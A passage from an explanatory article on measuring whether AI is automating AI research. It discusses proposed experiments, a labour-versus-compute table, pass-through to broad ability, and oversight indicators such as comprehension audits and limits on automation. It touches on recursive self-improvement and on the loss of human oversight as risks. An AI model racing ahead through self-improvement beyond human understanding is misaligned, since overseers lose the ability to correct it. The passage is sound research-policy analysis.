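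Chan and colleagues explain that benchmarks alone can't settle the disagreement, because real research has unclear goals, takes longer than benchmark tasks and requires people to coordinate several projects. Rising scores can therefore show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

A better test would give the same series of models both scored tasks and open questions, and have expert referees grade the answers to the open questions. If the grades rose along with the scores over several generations, Clark's argument would look much stronger, but if models got near-perfect scores while referees kept rejecting their papers, the PhD student's argument would look much stronger. Chan and colleagues also propose comparing AI alone, people alone, and people working with AI on the same tasks. As long as skilled people working with AI get better results than AI alone, AI is not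 ready to do that work without them.

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced, which would provide evidence from real projects. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as an advance. In a simple count, a hundred small speed-ups would count a hundred times as much as the invention of the transformer.

### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

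Researchers disagree about whether a fixed stock of chips would limit automated researchers. It soon would if useful experiments have to get bigger as models do. Whitfill and Wu found that company data could support either answer, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest past gains from better algorithms increased with scale. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, expect better algorithms to keep making experiments and training runs faster. Eleven of the 25 interviewees mentioned compute as a possible limit, though some saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve.

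The companies' own records could largely settle whether experiments have to grow along with the final models. For each new method, a company can compare the gain in its small tests with the gain in the final model. Experiments would have to grow if the smallest reliable test grew in step with the final models, but not if tests of the same absolute size kept predicting the results.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to measure how well algorithms from small training runs work in large ones. They concede that testing this at the scale of the leading models would take as much compute as training one. Very few organisations could afford that much compute, and nearly all of them are companies with a commercial reason to keep the results secret.

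### Same chips, more researchers

The most direct way to find out how far research labour can make up for scarce compute is to hold compute fixed, vary the labour and measure progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Doing this with human researchers would be very expensive, so they propose using AI agents instead. Ho and Whitfill's version randomises only the compute.

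An experiment could give teams of 10, 20, 40 or 160 agents the same chips and two months to reduce the compute needed to train a small model. The organisers would assign team sizes at random, so differences in the problem or the equipment should even out. At the end, they would train models of several sizes with each team's method and measure how much compute it saves.

The formula for combining labour and compute predicts how much more the larger teams should achieve. The table gives both inputs equal weight and sets the output of a ten-agent team at 1.

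| How easily labour replaces compute | 20 agents | 40 agents | 160 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.88 |
| Moderately (ρ = 0) | 1.41 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 1.46 | 2.25 | 6.25 |

Twenty agents would achieve almost the same amount in all three cases, so normal variation between teams would hide the difference. With 160 agents, the highest prediction is more than three times the lowest. The experiment would therefore need teams of very different sizes.

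The largest teams might do poorly because they lack chips or because their agents duplicate one another's work. To find out which, the organisers could give some of the 160-agent teams 16 times as many chips as a ten-agent team. If those teams also achieved about 16 times as much, the shortage of chips was holding the other large teams back. If they still did badly, duplicated work or a lack of good ideas would be the likelier cause.

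Cunningham and colleagues suggest an even easier approach: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. By the formula above, doubling the researchers increases progress by between 33% and 46%, and few managers could judge their own team's output precisely enough to distinguish values within that range. The survey would be informative only if the answers were extreme, for instance if managers expected almost no additional progress from extra researchers.

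Even a well-run trial would measure only the agents available at the time, and later agents might design better experiments and need fewer of them. A two-month deadline also favours quick improvements over ideas that take a year to work. In a comment on Ho and Whitfill's article, one reader doubted that such experiments were the right approach and wanted to study the barriers to automation instead, such as AI's difficulty in learning on the job. Studying those barriers would help to show whether full automation is near, but not how much a million automated researchers could do with the same chips.

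### Does skill at AI research bring broad ability?

Even if the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms accelerated, broad ones, such as skill at medicine or management, might not.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for broad capabilities depends on the pass-through, which is how much broad ability a given percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency adds:

growth of broad ability = growth of efficiency × pass-through

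Suppose each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by 20%. If the pass-through falls by 10% per doubling, the growth rate of broad ability is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 each time, so broad ability also accelerates. If the pass-through falls by 30%, the multiplier is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the growth of broad ability slows. After five doublings in the second case, efficiency would be growing about 2.5 times as fast as at the start, and broad ability about 42% as fast.

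The pass-through might fall because a program can check work on algorithms within minutes, while many other skills depend on data that is slow to collect. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. But they say it could spread if a narrow system working to raise its benchmark scores discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

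One company researcher told Field and colleagues that recursive self-improvement seemed to raise "all capabilities across the board". Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, agrees that AI is getting better at many tasks at once. He expects it to become reliable at tasks it now rarely completes, but not intelligent enough to transform whole fields. If he is right, AI will not become superhuman at AI research while remaining ordinary elsewhere, and it may never become an exceptional researcher that could drive recursive self-improvement.

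So far, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by about the same amount with each doubling of training compute, so Cunningham and colleagues guess that the pass-through is roughly constant. However, the index combines benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about abilities that nobody has found a way to score. Better evidence would come from testing each new generation on work far from AI research, such as an unfamiliar job that takes months, and checking whether each doubling of efficiency still brings as much improvement.

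Ho and Whitfill also want experiments on how much software progress comes from better data. One way is to train an old design on new data and a new design on old data. Suppose the old design needs 100 units of compute to reach some score with the old data and 20 with the new data, while the new design needs 50 with the old data. Better data then reduces the compute needed fivefold, and the better design reduces it twofold. If most real progress came from better data, Ho and Whitfill would think a software-driven explosion less likely, because researchers could achieve less through new algorithms alone.

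### Figures that only the companies have

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how far AI has automated AI research and how well people still oversee it. Outsiders can measure a few of them, for example by running public benchmarks or estimating a company's headcount from sites like LinkedIn. But only the companies know how their researchers spend their time, how often AI's work has defects, and how much AI contributes to major decisions such as launching a training run.

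The companies are also the only ones who know how they divide their compute. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI for research, or on what share of research spending this makes up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold, but it gave neither of these figures. Cunningham and colleagues also lack reliable figures for the compute used to train models since 2024, which they need to work out how fast algorithms are improving. Without these numbers, nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence whether the feedback loop has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

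Generation time is also worth tracking, because Ord's theorem shows that growth can become infinite only if generations keep getting shorter. Release dates are a poor guide to generation time, since a company can use a model internally before selling it. The company might release a model every six months but give its researchers a better one every two months. An accurate record would show when each model began helping to build its successor and how much it improved on its predecessor.

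Some of the indicators are easy to misread. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable until the last tasks are automated, so a company's research headcount could rise right up to that point, even as it automates its research. Many of their indicators also change only after automation has happened. If choosing research directions were the last job left to people, handing it to AI might barely change the share of tasks that AI does but could speed up progress dramatically.

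The companies might also understate automation in their figures to avoid regulation, or overstate it to impress investors. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organisations check the figures or collect them under contract. They suggest that companies report the most commercially sensitive figures confidentially to governments, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun publishing some of this information, including productivity estimates and how often people have to step in. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that none of it measures whether staff still understand the research, and that neither company has proposed values at which it would limit automation. Choosing such values would be difficult. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured more transparency, but they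 were divided over fixed limits. One of them, a forecaster, warned that the more concrete a limit is, the less it relates to the abstract risk of an explosion. For example, a company could stay below a limit on benchmark scores while its research accelerated in ways the benchmark did not measure.
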